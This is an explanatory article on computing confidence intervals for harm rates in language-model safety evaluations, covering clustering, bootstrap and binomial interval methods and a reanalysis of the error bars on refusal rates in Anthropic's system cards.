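# Confidence intervals for average harm rates in AI safety evaluations

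## What a harm rate estimates and what an interval claims

In a safety evaluation of a language model, developers, auditors or researchers send the model a set of prompts and count how many of its outputs are harmful. They usually publish the result as one number, an average over prompts, test suites or models. Because the test is finite, a second run would give a slightly different number. A confidence interval is a range around the result that expresses this uncertainty. The statistics behind it are old, but research on model evaluations had largely ignored them, as Miller (2024) complained in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, an Anthropic paper that sets out the basic formulas.

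Suppose an evaluator sends 200 prompts to a model and collects five answers to each. A second language model, called the judge, labels each of the 1,000 answers as harmful or harmless in place of a person, and flags 12 as harmful. The flagged answers come from only four prompts, which have five, four, two and one flagged answers respectively. These figures are invented, but one would expect this kind of clumping if a few prompts get past the model's refusals and most do not.

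The share of flagged answers, 12 in 1,000 or 1.2%, estimates a harm rate, which is the probability that an output drawn in a stated way is harmful under a stated rule. The way outputs are drawn includes the prompts, the model and the sampling settings, and changing any of these can change the harm rate itself. Miller gives an example with temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. In a true/false test where the chance of a correct answer varies evenly between one third and one across questions, lowering the temperature to zero raises the expected score from 2/3 to 3/4. An interval can be right or wrong only once the evaluator has stated the target quantity, the exact number that the estimate is meant to approximate.

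If the evaluator repeated the whole evaluation many times, the estimate would vary. The bias of the estimate is the gap between its average over these repetitions and the target quantity. Its variance is its average squared distance from its own average, and the standard error is the square root of the variance, which has the same units as the harm rate. A 95% confidence interval is a range computed from the data by a rule that captures the target in 95% of repetitions. The usual interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For safety claims, the upper end often matters more. A one-sided 95% upper bound is the estimate plus 1.645 standard errors, and the evaluator claims that the harm rate does not exceed it.

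Coverage is the share of repetitions in which the interval contains the target. The 95% is therefore a property of the rule, not the probability that the truth lies inside this particular interval. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) points out that the second reading applies to Bayesian credible intervals. Nobody knows the true rate in a real evaluation, so statisticians check coverage by simulation. They fix a true rate, generate thousands of artificial data sets from it, compute an interval from each and count how many intervals contain the true rate.

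### The list and the population behind it

The 1.2% can estimate two different harm rates. One is the rate on these 200 prompts, which the evaluator would know exactly with unlimited answers to each. The other is the rate on the wider population of prompts that the 200 represent. *New Report* (February 2026), a summary by the US standards agency NIST of its publication AI 800-3, makes the same distinction for tests of ability, between "benchmark accuracy" on a fixed list of questions and "generalized accuracy" across similar questions.

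Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, thinks the fixed list is rarely the right target. It suits cases where those exact items matter, such as a driving test with published questions or a handful of famous open problems. It also suits a safety team checking whether a patch repaired 200 known failures, but not one predicting how the model will treat users.

The population reading, however, relies on Miller's assumption that the questions are random draws from a hypothetical, infinite and unseen population. Red-teamers, the people who write attack prompts, do not draw at random. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) likewise allows a population-level reading of its own intervals only if the test items are representative of the target population. If the 200 prompts are tamer than real attacks, the interval will be in the wrong place however carefully the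 evaluator computes its width.

### Four sources of error

Prompt choice comes first. Another 200 prompts would contain more or fewer of the kind that break the model. Second, the model happened to give these five answers and might have given others. Besides random sampling of words, *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a post for the ICLR 2026 conference, lists hardware and the test environment among the causes of such variation. With n prompts and K answers to each, the two sources add up in a simple way:

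variance of the estimate = (variance between prompts + average variance within a prompt / K) / n

"Variance between prompts" means the variance of the prompts' true harm rates. In the example, it is about 0.0084, and the variance within a prompt is about 0.0035. The standard error is therefore √((0.0084 + 0.0035/5)/200), or 0.67 percentage points. For the fixed list, the between-prompt term drops out because every repetition uses the same prompts.

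| Calculation from the same 12 flags | Standard error (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 answers treated as independent | 0.34 | 0.5% to 1.9% |
| Population of prompts, from 200 prompt averages | 0.67 | −0.1% to 2.5% |
| These 200 prompts only | 0.19 | 0.8% to 1.6% |

The top row uses the textbook formula for a proportion, √(p(1 − p)/N), with N = 1,000, but this formula fits neither target. The five answers to a prompt form a cluster, a group of results that are not independent, so Miller warns against pooling them. Deng, Knoblich and Lu (2018) show in *Applying the Delta Method in Metric Analytics* that with clusters of equal size K, the variance grows by the factor 1 + (K − 1)ρ, where ρ is the share of the total variance that lies between clusters. Here ρ is about 0.71 and the factor is 3.8, so the 1,000 answers carry as much information as about 260 independent ones. If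 the 12 flags had fallen on 12 different prompts, the top row would have been about right.

Even infinitely many answers per prompt would lower the population standard error only from 0.67 to 0.65 points. Rerunning the test on the same prompts doesn't reveal the uncertainty from the choice of prompts, because the spread between reruns reflects only the variation in answers. It is a poor measure even of that variation. In Wang's simulation with 100 questions and five runs, the variance estimate computed from the five run averages was about 500 times as variable as the estimate computed question by question.

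The target can also be a finite pool of N prompts from which the 200 were drawn at random. Survey statisticians then multiply the between-prompt part of the variance by 1 − 200/N. With a pool of 400, the standard error is 0.50 points. It rises toward the population figure as N grows, and at N = 200 it equals the figure for the fixed list.

The third source is the judge's wrong labels. A judge that wrongly flags one in a hundred harmless answers would produce about ten flags on a harmless model, which is most of the 12. Adding prompts does not fix this, because the number of wrong flags grows in proportion. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, measured a related effect, the disagreement between judges, on 141 prompt-and-response items from the safety benchmark AILuminate. The choice among three judge models accounted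 for 43.8% of the variance, and the wording of the judging prompt for less than 0.5%. Three judges are few for estimating a variance, although the judge-related terms together stayed between 68% and 83% of the variance when Messing dropped any one judge. In separate data on human votes between pairs of chatbots, he found that the coverage of ordinary 95% intervals fell as the number of items rose, because the intervals narrowed around a centre that the choice of judge had shifted.

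An evaluator can measure the judge's mistakes on a calibration set, which contains outputs labelled by both people and the judge, and then correct for them. But this measurement is also an estimate, and its error is the fourth source. If the one-in-a-hundred figure came from 100 harmless outputs, its standard error is about one percentage point, nearly as large as the harm rate in question. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) therefore includes variance from both the test set and the calibration set in its interval.

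### Why 1.96, and when it fails

The number 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, the bell curve, which has 95% of its probability within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. The central limit theorem justifies its use. If n independent draws come from one distribution with mean μ and finite variance σ², the distribution of their average approaches a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²/n as n grows, whatever the shape of the original distribution. The average of the harm labels from enough independent prompts is therefore approximately normally distributed, even though each label is either zero or one.

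The coverage of a 95% interval built on this theorem approaches 95% as the sample grows, but it isn't guaranteed to equal 95% at any particular sample size. Bowyer and colleagues simulated 20,000 data sets of 100 independent questions, with true success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Coverage approaches 95% more slowly when the data are skewed. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (Hesterberg, 2014) rejects the classroom rule that 30 observations are enough and suggests thinking of 5,000 instead.

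Harm data are extremely skewed. In the example, 196 of the 200 prompts contribute zero and the other four account for the entire average. The lower limit of −0.1%, which is impossible for a probability, is a sign that the normal approximation handles this skew poorly. The upper bound of 2.3% (1.2 plus 1.645 times 0.67) comes from the same approximation and is equally suspect, even though it looks plausible.

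### The bootstrap

The bootstrap estimates the standard error by resampling the data instead of using a formula. The evaluator draws 200 prompts at random from the 200 in the data, with replacement, so some prompts appear more than once and others not at all. Each drawn prompt keeps its five answers. The evaluator computes the harm rate on this resample and repeats the procedure perhaps 10,000 times. The standard deviation of the resulting harm rates is the bootstrap standard error, and the range containing their middle 95% is the percentile interval.

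For the invented evaluation, the percentile interval runs from about 0.1% to 2.7%. It is lopsided, as it should be, and stays above zero. But it doesn't make up for the lack of data, because all the information about harm still comes from four prompts. Nearly 2% of the resamples include none of them and give a harm rate of zero. Hesterberg warns that percentile intervals are too short in small samples, and Bowyer and colleagues found that in such samples they contain the true value less often than they should.

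The bootstrap works only if the evaluator resamples the independent unit. Resampling single answers instead of whole prompts would give the misleading 0.34 points from the table. The independent unit may also be larger than a prompt. Miller's example is MGSM, a mathematics test whose 2,500 questions are 250 questions in several languages. On real model results, the standard error was 0.86 points when he treated all 2,500 as independent and 1.62 when he grouped the translations. Similarly, 200 prompts written from ten templates are closer to ten observations than to 200. With so few clusters, both the clustered standard error and the cluster bootstrap's estimate are too small on average, even when the evaluator chooses the right unit. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) applies this known result to benchmarks drawn from two to ten sources.

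### Formulas with estimated inputs

The number of interest is often a function of the harm rate. For example, a company may want to know the probability that at least one of 100 new requests, drawn independently from the same population and answered once each, gets a harmful answer. If the harm rate is p, this probability is g(p) = 1 − (1 − p)^100. Substituting the estimated harm rate of 1.2% for p gives 70%. This is called a plug-in estimate because it uses an estimated parameter as if it were known.

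The delta method supplies a standard error. Close to the true p, a smooth curve is almost a straight line, so an error in p reaches the result multiplied by the slope:

standard error of g(p̂) ≈ |g′(p)| × standard error of p̂

where p̂ is the estimate of p. At 1.2% the slope is about 30, and 30 times 0.67 points makes 20 points. With several independent inputs, one squares each slope, multiplies it by the variance of its input and adds up the products; inputs computed from the same data need a covariance term as well. The method inherits the large-sample condition of the central limit theorem and adds one of its own, that the curve must be nearly straight over the range in which the estimate is likely to fall. Here it is not: 70% plus 1.96 times 20 points is well over 100%. Since g always rises with p, the evaluator can do better by putting the upper bound for p, 2.3%, straight into the formula,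 which gives about 90%.

Curvature also causes bias. Suppose p̂ is itself unbiased. Its errors above and below p then cancel on average, but after a trip through a curved formula they no longer do. Carrying the expansion one term further than the delta method gives the size of the effect:

bias of g(p̂) ≈ ½ × g″(p) × variance of p̂

If the true harm rate for the 100 requests is 1.2%, the second derivative g″(p) = −100 × 99 × (1 − p)^98 is about −3,030, and the variance of p̂ is 0.0000455. Half their product is −0.069, so over many repetitions the plug-in estimate would average about 63% when the truth is 70%. This error is dangerous because it understates the risk. A formula that curves the other way would overstate it.

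A bias of seven points is hard to detect in a single evaluation with a standard error of 20 points, but it matters when many results are averaged. Suppose 100 models share the same true rate and the evaluator tests each on its own 200 prompts, computes the plug-in estimate for each and averages the 100 results. The standard error falls to two points and the bias stays at seven, so a 95% interval of plus or minus four points around the average would contain the truth less than one time in ten. Adding models narrows the interval without reducing the bias, so it would contain the truth even less often. Testing each model on more prompts helps, because with n prompts per model the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n and the standard error only in proportion to 1/√n.

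The evaluator can also estimate the bias, using either the formula or the bootstrap, and subtract it. The bootstrap estimate of the bias is the mean of the resampled results minus the original result. Deng and colleagues tried a formula-based correction on the relative difference between two averages. With 20 yes-or-no observations in each group, the delta-method interval contained the true value in 94.0% of 10,000 simulated data sets without the correction and in 94.9% with it. At 2,000 observations, the correction made no visible difference.

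## Error bars on the refusal rates in Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic publishes a system card with each new Claude model. One table in the card gives the share of harmless responses to requests that clearly break the company's usage rules, with a ± figure. An automatic grader labels the responses, and the harm rate is one minus the harmless share. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (August 2025) reports a share of 98.76% (± 0.29%) for Claude Opus 4.1 and 97.27% (± 0.43%) for its predecessor, Claude Opus 4, so the harm rates are 1.24% and 2.73%.

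Anthropic does not define the ± in this table. If it is a standard error, the 95% interval for Opus 4.1 runs from 98.19% to 99.33%. If it is already the half-width of a 95% interval, which is 1.96 standard errors, the interval runs only from 98.47% to 99.05%. The two readings also imply tests of very different size. Rearranged, the textbook formula for the standard error of a proportion gives the number of independent responses:

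n = p(1 − p) / (standard error)²

For Opus 4.1, p(1 − p) is 0.01225. Dividing by 0.0029² gives about 1,500 independent responses, and dividing by (0.0029/1.96)² gives about 5,600.

The same arithmetic works for the first Claude 4 card of May 2025, which reported 98.43% (± 0.30%) for Opus 4, and for Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5. The 2026 card gives two results per model, one through the programming interface (API) without a system prompt and one on the consumer site claude.ai, where a system prompt adds safety instructions.

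| Card and model | Harmless responses | Independent responses if ± is a standard error | If ± is a 95% half-width |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025, Opus 4 | 98.43% (± 0.30%) | 1,700 | 6,600 |
| August 2025, Opus 4 | 97.27% (± 0.43%) | 1,400 | 5,500 |
| August 2025, Opus 4.1 | 98.76% (± 0.29%) | 1,500 | 5,600 |
| July 2026, Opus 5, API | 96.34% (± 0.16%) | 13,800 | 52,900 |
| July 2026, Opus 5, claude.ai | 98.54% (± 0.14%) | 7,300 | 28,200 |

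### What the ± stands for

Both conventions are in use. Arawjo (2026), in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, complains that AI developers mostly draw error bars of one standard error, which capture the true value only about 68% of the time, and rarely label them. One of his examples is a set of Anthropic benchmark results with error bars labeled as coming from "bootstrap sampling within problems". That label doesn't give the confidence level. Taken literally, it also means the bars reflect only the variation between answers to the same problem, not the choice of problems.

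The error bars on the refusal rates are much more likely to be 95% confidence intervals than standard errors. Anthropic labels other error bars in the Opus 4.1 addendum as 95% confidence intervals, and in the May card it describes one refusal rate as within the "margin of error" of another, a term that usually means a 95% half-width. The neighbouring table, on harmless requests that the model wrongly refused, provides stronger evidence. In its standard mode, Opus 4.1 refused 0.13% (± 0.15%) of them. A half-width of 1.96 standard errors can be larger than the rate, but an ordinary standard error cannot. With a single refusal among n requests, the rate and the standard error are both 1/n, and every further refusal raises the rate faster than the standard error. The 2026 card has similar entries, such as a harm rate of 0.05% (± 0.09%) for Claude Fable 5 on suicide and self-harm.

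The error bars on two entries in the August table, 0.04% (± 0.10%) and 0.01% (± 0.07%), are too wide even for 1.96 standard errors, so Anthropic may have used a formula that adjusts for very rare events. But no entry in the tables fits a plain standard error, and the larger counts in the last column are the ones to use.

### One response, one observation?

Miller starts from the simplest case, in which all n results are independent. If sᵢ is the score of result i (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless) and s̄ is the average score, the standard error is

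SE = √( Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² / (n(n − 1)) )

When every score is zero or one, this is practically the same as √(s̄(1 − s̄)/n). With 5,600 responses and a harm rate of 1.24%, the standard error is 0.148 percentage points, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives the published 0.29.

Anthropic seems to have used this formula in August 2025. The overall rate is the average of two modes, standard thinking and extended thinking, in which the model reasons at greater length before it answers. The addendum gives a separate ± for each mode and model, and all four imply between 2,750 and 2,790 independent responses, although the harm rates range from 0.9% to 3.1%. The overall figures imply twice as many, so the calculation treated the two modes' responses as independent of each other. This is wrong if Anthropic sent the same prompts in both modes, the natural way to run the test, because a prompt that gets a harmful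 response in one mode is more likely to get one in the other.

Miller's clustered standard error allows for this. Results from the same prompt form a cluster c, and the formula adds the products of the deviations for every pair of results inside a cluster:

SE(clustered) = √( SE² + (1/n²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} (s_{i,c} − s̄)(s_{j,c} − s̄) )

If the results within each cluster are unrelated, the products cancel out and the simple standard error remains. If the results within each cluster are identical, each cluster counts as one observation.

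If 2,800 prompts each went to Opus 4.1 in both modes, the published rates imply about 43 harmful responses with standard thinking and 26 with extended thinking. Suppose also that 20 prompts produced a harmful response in both modes. The squared deviations of the individual responses then add up to about 68, and the pair products add about 39. The standard error is √(68 + 39)/5,600, or 0.185 percentage points, and accounting for clustering increases the half-width of the 95% interval from 0.29 to 0.36 points. When harm is rare, a quick check is to square the number of harmful responses in each cluster, add the squares and take the square root, which approximates the standard error of the total number of harmful responses. Here 20 clusters have two harmful responses and 29 have one, which gives √109, or about 10.4, compared with √69, or about 8.3, for independent responses.

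Anthropic seems to have accounted for clusters in the May 2025 card and stopped doing so in August, though it has not described either calculation. In May, the half-widths for Opus 4 were 0.40 points in standard mode and 0.26 in extended mode. If the modes were independent, the overall half-width would be √(0.40² + 0.26²)/2 = 0.24, but Anthropic reported 0.30. A correlation of about 0.64 between the two estimates would explain the gap, and the other three rows of that table imply correlations between 0.60 and 0.67. The May test also used "tens of thousands" of prompts per model in several languages, and even 20,000 independent responses would have given a half-width of only 0.17. An average that weights policy areas unequally could also widen an interval.

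The simple formula appears to be back in the 2026 card, where it matters more. Anthropic tested prompts from 16 policy areas in seven languages. The error bars imply 26,000 to 29,000 independent responses for results from a single thinking mode and 53,000 to 62,000 for results that combine both modes, so the second mode's responses are again counted as fully independent. If the seven language versions are translations of the same prompts, each original prompt contributes 14 responses (seven languages in two modes) to Opus 5's API result, and the 53,000 responses come from fewer than 4,000 originals. The variance then grows by a factor of 1 + 13ρ, where ρ is again the between-prompt share of the variance. The published ± 0.16 becomes ± 0.35 at ρ = 0.3 and ± 0.60 at the extreme of ρ = 1.

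The size of ρ has to be measured, and Miller's results on real models vary widely. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was about three times the simple one (1.34 against 0.44). On RACE-H, with 3,498 questions about 1,045 passages, it was only a tenth larger. Miller recommends that developers report the number of questions and the number of clusters beside every score. Anthropic has not done this in its refusal tables, and outsiders cannot correct the intervals without the cluster counts.

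All of these intervals are for the wider population of prompts. The published half-widths may be too wide for a claim about only the prompts tested. In both cases, the intervals don't account for the grader's mistakes.

### More prompts or more answers

A developer can narrow the interval by writing new prompts or by collecting more answers to the old ones. Answers are cheaper. To see how far they help, one can rewrite Miller's split of the variance as

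variance with K answers = variance with one answer × (1 + (K − 1)ρ) / K

As K grows, the multiplier falls toward ρ. In Miller's example, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. The variance between questions is then 1/12, the average variance within a question is 1/6, and ρ is one third. Compared with one answer per question, two answers cut the variance of the average score by a third, four by a half and six by five ninths. No number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds.

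For harm, ρ depends on how the harmful responses are spread across prompts. If every prompt had the same 1.24% chance of a harmful response, ρ would be zero and a repeated answer would narrow the interval as much as a new prompt. If 1.24% of prompts always produced a harmful response and the rest never did, ρ would be one and repeats would add no information. With 2,800 prompts and ρ = 0.5, the half-width is 0.41 percentage points with one answer per prompt and 0.32 with five. Infinitely many answers per prompt would bring it to 0.29, the same as 5,600 prompts with one answer each. In general, repeats can narrow the interval no more than multiplying the number of prompts by 1/ρ would.

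Miller also suggests removing the within-prompt part by reading the probability of the answer from the model instead of sampling an answer. This works for multiple-choice tests where the answer is a single token, but it is of little use when the grader has to judge a whole response.

In July 2026, the job-search company Indeed published a simulation that compared five ways to resample repeated answers in a bootstrap. The simulated model sorted inputs into four categories and was right 70% of the time, and this single-answer accuracy was the quantity to be estimated. Indeed varied the number of inputs N (100, 200 or 400) and the number of runs per input k (1, 2, 3 or 5). For each setting, it generated 2,000 data sets and computed a percentile interval from 5,000 bootstrap samples of each. The table gives the results for 200 inputs.

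| Scheme | Runs per input | Coverage | Average width (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resample inputs, one run each | 1 | 96.0% | 12.7 |
| Resample inputs, then draw one of their runs | 5 | 100.0% | 12.7 |
| Resample inputs with all their runs (cluster bootstrap) | 5 | 95.2% | 5.9 |
| Resample inputs, then resample their runs (hierarchical) | 5 | 98.9% | 7.8 |
| Reduce the runs to their most common label, then resample inputs | 5 | 0.0% | 8.9 |

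With 2,000 data sets, a coverage figure is uncertain by about one percentage point either way, so 96.0% and 95.2% are both compatible with 95%. With five runs per input, the cluster bootstrap's coverage stayed between 94.8% and 95.8% at all three values of N. Drawing a single run per input gives an interval for a one-run estimate, but the actual estimate averages five runs and is more precise. The hierarchical scheme counts the within-input variation roughly twice, because the differences between input averages already include it and resampling the runs adds it again.

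Coverage is zero for the most common label because the scheme estimates the accuracy of a majority vote instead of a single run, not because the bootstrap is at fault. With two labels and a 70% chance of being right on each run, the majority of three runs is right 78% of the time, so the interval narrows around 78%. In a safety evaluation, taking the most common label would hide harm, because a prompt that gets a harmful answer 10% of the time would get a harmful majority out of three answers less than 3% of the time.

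The schemes should rank the same way on refusal tests, but the differences in width may not be the same. In Indeed's simulation ρ was only about 0.025, so almost all the variation came from the runs, and the hierarchical intervals were 31% wider than those of the cluster bootstrap. At ρ = 0.71, the value in the invented evaluation of 200 prompts above, the hierarchical intervals would be about 3% wider. Indeed's estimates of ρ on a real benchmark, for the difference between two ways of prompting, ranged from about 0 to 0.89 depending on the model and subject. Indeed recommends starting with three to five runs per input, partly because ρ cannot be estimated from a single run.

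The simulation also does not show that the cluster bootstrap is reliable for harm rates near 1%. It used an accuracy of 70%, where the data are much less skewed than harm data, and an ordinary normal interval did about as well as the bootstrap (94.7% coverage against 95.2%).

### Comparing two models on the same prompts

Anthropic tested Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 side by side in August 2025, and Opus 4.1's harm rate was 1.49 percentage points lower. If the two results were independent, their variances would add, and the half-width of the confidence interval for the difference would be √(0.29² + 0.43²) = 0.52 points. The resulting interval of 0.97 to 2.01 points excludes zero, so chance alone does not explain the difference.

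This calculation wastes information if both models answered the same prompts. Some prompts are harder to refuse than others, for almost any model, and this shared difficulty cancels when one subtracts the scores prompt by prompt. Miller therefore computes the standard error from the individual differences, which comes to the same as

SE(paired) = √( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × r )

where r is the correlation between the two models' scores. If r were 0.5, the half-width for Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 would shrink from 0.52 to 0.38 points. In counts, 5,600 matched responses would contain 153 harmful ones from Opus 4 and 69 from Opus 4.1, and r = 0.5 means that about 52 of the 69 fall on prompts where Opus 4 also failed. These 52 cancel. The comparison then depends on the 101 responses where only Opus 4 did harm and the 17 where only Opus 4.1 did. Anthropic did not publish the correlation, and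 nobody can recover it from two separate percentages.

Wider intervals can change the conclusion when two models have similar harm rates. In the 2026 card, the API harm rate of Opus 5 is 0.31 points higher than Claude Sonnet 5's. Combining the published half-widths gives a margin of ± 0.22 on the difference, so the difference looks real. If translated prompts widen both intervals as at ρ = 0.3, the margin becomes ± 0.48 and the difference could be zero. Pairing the prompts would narrow the margin again, by an unknown amount. A comparison that is both paired and clustered would settle the question. Miller's formula for this applies the clustered standard error to the differences, but it requires the response-level data.

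The same reasoning gives the number of prompts required to detect a difference δ between two models:

n = (z_{α/2} + z_β)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

Here ω² is the variance across prompts of the difference between the models' true rates, σ_A² and σ_B² are the average variances within a prompt, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of answers. For a 5% false-positive rate and an 80% chance of detection, the z values are 1.96 and 0.84. In Miller's example, detecting a three-point difference takes 969 questions if ω² = 1/9 and there is no variation within questions. Harm rates have a smaller variance, but the differences of interest are smaller too. If two models disagreed as often as in the counts above, the term in brackets would be about 0.021, and detecting a half-point difference would take about 6,500 independent prompts.

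### One model, two cards

Opus 4's harmless rate was 98.43% (± 0.30%) in the May 2025 card and 97.27% (± 0.43%) in the August 2025 card. Its harm rate rose by almost three quarters, from 1.57% to 2.73%, although the model's name was the same. Anthropic left the May figure unchanged in the September 2025 revision of its *System Card* (2025), which lists a correction to a coding test but none to refusal rates.

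Chance is also a poor explanation for the 1.16-point difference. The two half-widths combine to 0.52 points, so even if each ± were a standard error, the difference would be more than twice its standard error.

Between the two cards, Anthropic added policy areas to the test, replaced a small subset of the prompts, and ran the evaluation only in English in August, after using several languages in May. It has not reported how much each change contributed to the difference in harm rates. If the old prompts kept their harm rate of 1.57% and new policy areas made up a fifth of the August test, a harm rate of 7.4% in the new areas would produce the August figure. The one-fifth share and the 7.4% rate are invented, but they show that a modest change in the mix of prompts could account for the difference even if the model's behaviour on any given prompt stayed the same.

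Neither error bar accounts for such a change, because the May and August intervals each apply only to that month's mixture of languages and policy areas. With a million prompts in each test, both intervals would be very narrow, but the gap would remain because the two tests measure different averages. Miller's unpaired formula allows a comparison between two reports that used different questions, but only if both sets of questions are random subsets of the same evaluation, and these were not.

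Comparing scores across the cards can therefore be misleading. Opus 4.1's score of 98.76% is 0.33 points higher than Opus 4's May result and 1.49 points higher than Opus 4's result on the August test. Opus 4 also scored 98.76% in May with additional safeguards switched on, but this match is a coincidence because the two scores come from different tests.

Anthropic addresses this by scoring older models again on each new version of the test, which makes comparisons within a card fair. It notes in the 2026 card that earlier models' results differ from those in previous cards because of routine updates to the evaluations. But rescoring does not quantify the uncertainty that comes from revising the test. One revision moved the result for Opus 4 by almost four times the half-width of the error bar printed in May. Readers could tell how much of such a shift comes from the languages and how much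 from the policy areas only if Anthropic published separate rates for each, on prompts that both versions share.

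## Few prompts or no failures at all

Anthropic's refusal tests contain thousands of responses, including dozens of harmful ones, but many evaluations are far smaller. Bowyer and colleagues note that specialised benchmarks often have only tens to hundreds of examples per task because their questions are expensive to write. A good model may pass a safety test of that size without a single failure, and the textbook interval then collapses to zero width.

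Suppose a model's true harm rate is 1% and an evaluator sends it 100 independent prompts, with one answer to each. The chance of seeing no harmful answer is 0.99^100, or 36.6%. In that case the estimated rate is zero and the estimated standard error is √(0 × 1/100) = 0, so the 95% interval runs from 0% to 0%. With one to five failures the interval does contain 1%, and six or more are very rare, so coverage is about 63% instead of 95%. Nearly all the intervals that miss the true rate are too low. The bootstrap also gives an interval from 0% to 0% when there are no failures, because every resample of 100 zeros is another 100 zeros. Clustered standard errors are zero in this case too.

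Statisticians call this textbook interval the Wald interval, after the test it comes from. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, show that for any fixed number of trials, its coverage approaches zero as the true rate approaches zero. Adding trials raises coverage only erratically. At a true rate of 0.5%, coverage reaches 94.5% with 591 trials, then drops to 79.2% with 592. It drops because with 592 trials the interval around a single failure ends just below 0.5%, and exactly one failure occurs in 15% of repetitions.

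### Four intervals for the same count

Let X be the number of failures in n trials, p̂ = X/n the observed rate and z = 1.96. The Wald interval is

p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

The Wilson interval starts from the same normal approximation but doesn't put the estimate into the standard error. It keeps every rate p for which p̂ lies within 1.96 of p's own standard errors, √(p(1 − p)/n). Solving that condition for p gives

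(X + z²/2)/(n + z²) ± (z√n/(n + z²)) × √(p̂(1 − p̂) + z²/(4n))

The term z²/(4n) keeps the width above zero when X is zero.

The Clopper-Pearson interval uses the binomial distribution instead of the normal approximation. Its lower limit is the rate at which X or more failures would have a 2.5% probability, and its upper limit is the rate at which X or fewer failures would have that probability. If X is zero, the lower limit is zero.

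The last of the four is Bayesian and starts from a prior distribution, which describes what the evaluator believes about the rate before the test. If every rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely beforehand, the distribution after the test (the posterior) is the beta distribution Beta(X + 1, n − X + 1). The interval leaves out 2.5% of the posterior probability at each end.

| Method | 0 failures in 100 | 1 failure in 100 | 3 failures in 100 |
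|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0% to 0% | −0.95% to 2.95% | −0.34% to 6.34% |
| Wilson | 0% to 3.70% | 0.18% to 5.45% | 1.03% to 8.45% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0% to 3.62% | 0.03% to 5.45% | 0.62% to 8.52% |
| Beta posterior, uniform prior | 0.03% to 3.59% | 0.24% to 5.39% | 1.09% to 8.44% |

All the methods except Wald give nearly the same upper limits. Their lower limits differ, which affects coverage at typical harm rates. With 100 trials there are few possible counts, so one can compute coverage exactly by adding the probabilities of the counts whose interval contains the true rate.

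| True harm rate | Wald | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson | Beta posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63.3% | 92.1% | 98.2% | 92.1% |
| 0.2% | 18.1% | 98.3% | 98.3% | 81.9% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 90.5% | 99.5% | 90.5% |
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 0.0% |

Only Clopper-Pearson keeps its coverage above 95% in every row, and it does so by construction. The interval lies wholly above the true rate only if the count falls in an upper tail with a probability of at most 2.5% at that rate, and wholly below only if the count falls in a lower tail with the same limit. The total probability of a miss is therefore at most 5%. It is usually well under that, because counts are whole numbers and a tail rarely has a probability of exactly 2.5%. At a true rate of 1%, the interval lies above the true rate when there are four or more failures, which has a probability of 1.8%. It never lies below, because even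 zero failures is a common result. The interval is therefore wider than 95% coverage requires. Brown and colleagues call it "wastefully conservative" and recommend it only to people who insist that coverage never fall below the stated level.

The coverage of Wilson intervals falls below 95% at some true rates. It is lowest at a true rate of about 0.18/n, where Brown and colleagues put it at 83.8% for large n. At that rate, a single failure is enough to put the whole interval above the true rate. The Beta interval is worse at very low rates. With 100 prompts, its lower limit is at least 0.025% even when there are no failures, so it never contains a true rate below that. Brown and colleagues fix this problem in a related interval by setting the lower limit to zero when there are no failures.

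For a safety claim, the direction of these errors matters as much as their frequency. At the rates in the table, the Wilson and Beta intervals miss only by overstating the harm, so their upper ends never fall below the true rate. The case for Clopper-Pearson is stronger if the claim is a one-sided 95% bound. After zero failures in 100 prompts, the Clopper-Pearson bound is 2.95% and the one-sided Wilson bound is 2.63%. A model whose true rate is just above 2.63% passes all 100 prompts about 7% of the time, so the Wilson bound falls below the true rate more often than the 5% allowed. Clopper-Pearson guarantees that this happens at most 5% of the time, and its bound here is only about a third of a percentage point higher.

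A Bayesian bound also depends on the prior. After 100 prompts with no failures, the one-sided upper bound is 2.9% with the uniform prior and 1.9% with the Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), though statisticians consider both uninformative. A model with a failure rate just above 1.9% would still pass all 100 prompts about 15% of the time. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, see such conflicts as a reason to include real prior knowledge in the calculation. They also warn against using a cautious upper bound as an input to later decisions, where the caution can backfire.

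### What the simulations tested

Bowyer and colleagues compared these methods on artificial benchmarks. They drew 100 true accuracy rates evenly from 0 to 1. For each rate, they generated 200 data sets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), for a total of 80,000. They repeated this with five random seeds and built intervals at 100 confidence levels between 80% and 99.5%.

With independent questions, the Wald and bootstrap intervals contained the true value less often than their stated level at every sample size, including 100 questions, where coverage was the 92.5% reported earlier. Wilson and Beta intervals came close to the stated level even with three questions, while Clopper-Pearson intervals were too wide. Bowyer and colleagues therefore recommend Wilson or Beta intervals.

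In the clustered setting, questions belonged to tasks of varying difficulty. The target was the overall accuracy θ, and each task's own accuracy was drawn from Beta(dθ, d(1 − θ)), where d controls how alike the tasks are. The between-cluster share of variance used earlier is ρ = 1/(1 + d), which is typically near 0.6 under the simulation's distribution for d. Both the simple and the clustered standard errors gave intervals with too little coverage at small sample sizes. Only a Bayesian model of the clusters kept its nominal coverage at every size. It draws 10,000 pairs of θ and d from the prior, weights each pair by how well it predicts the observed task scores, and uses the middle 95% of the weighted θ values as the interval.

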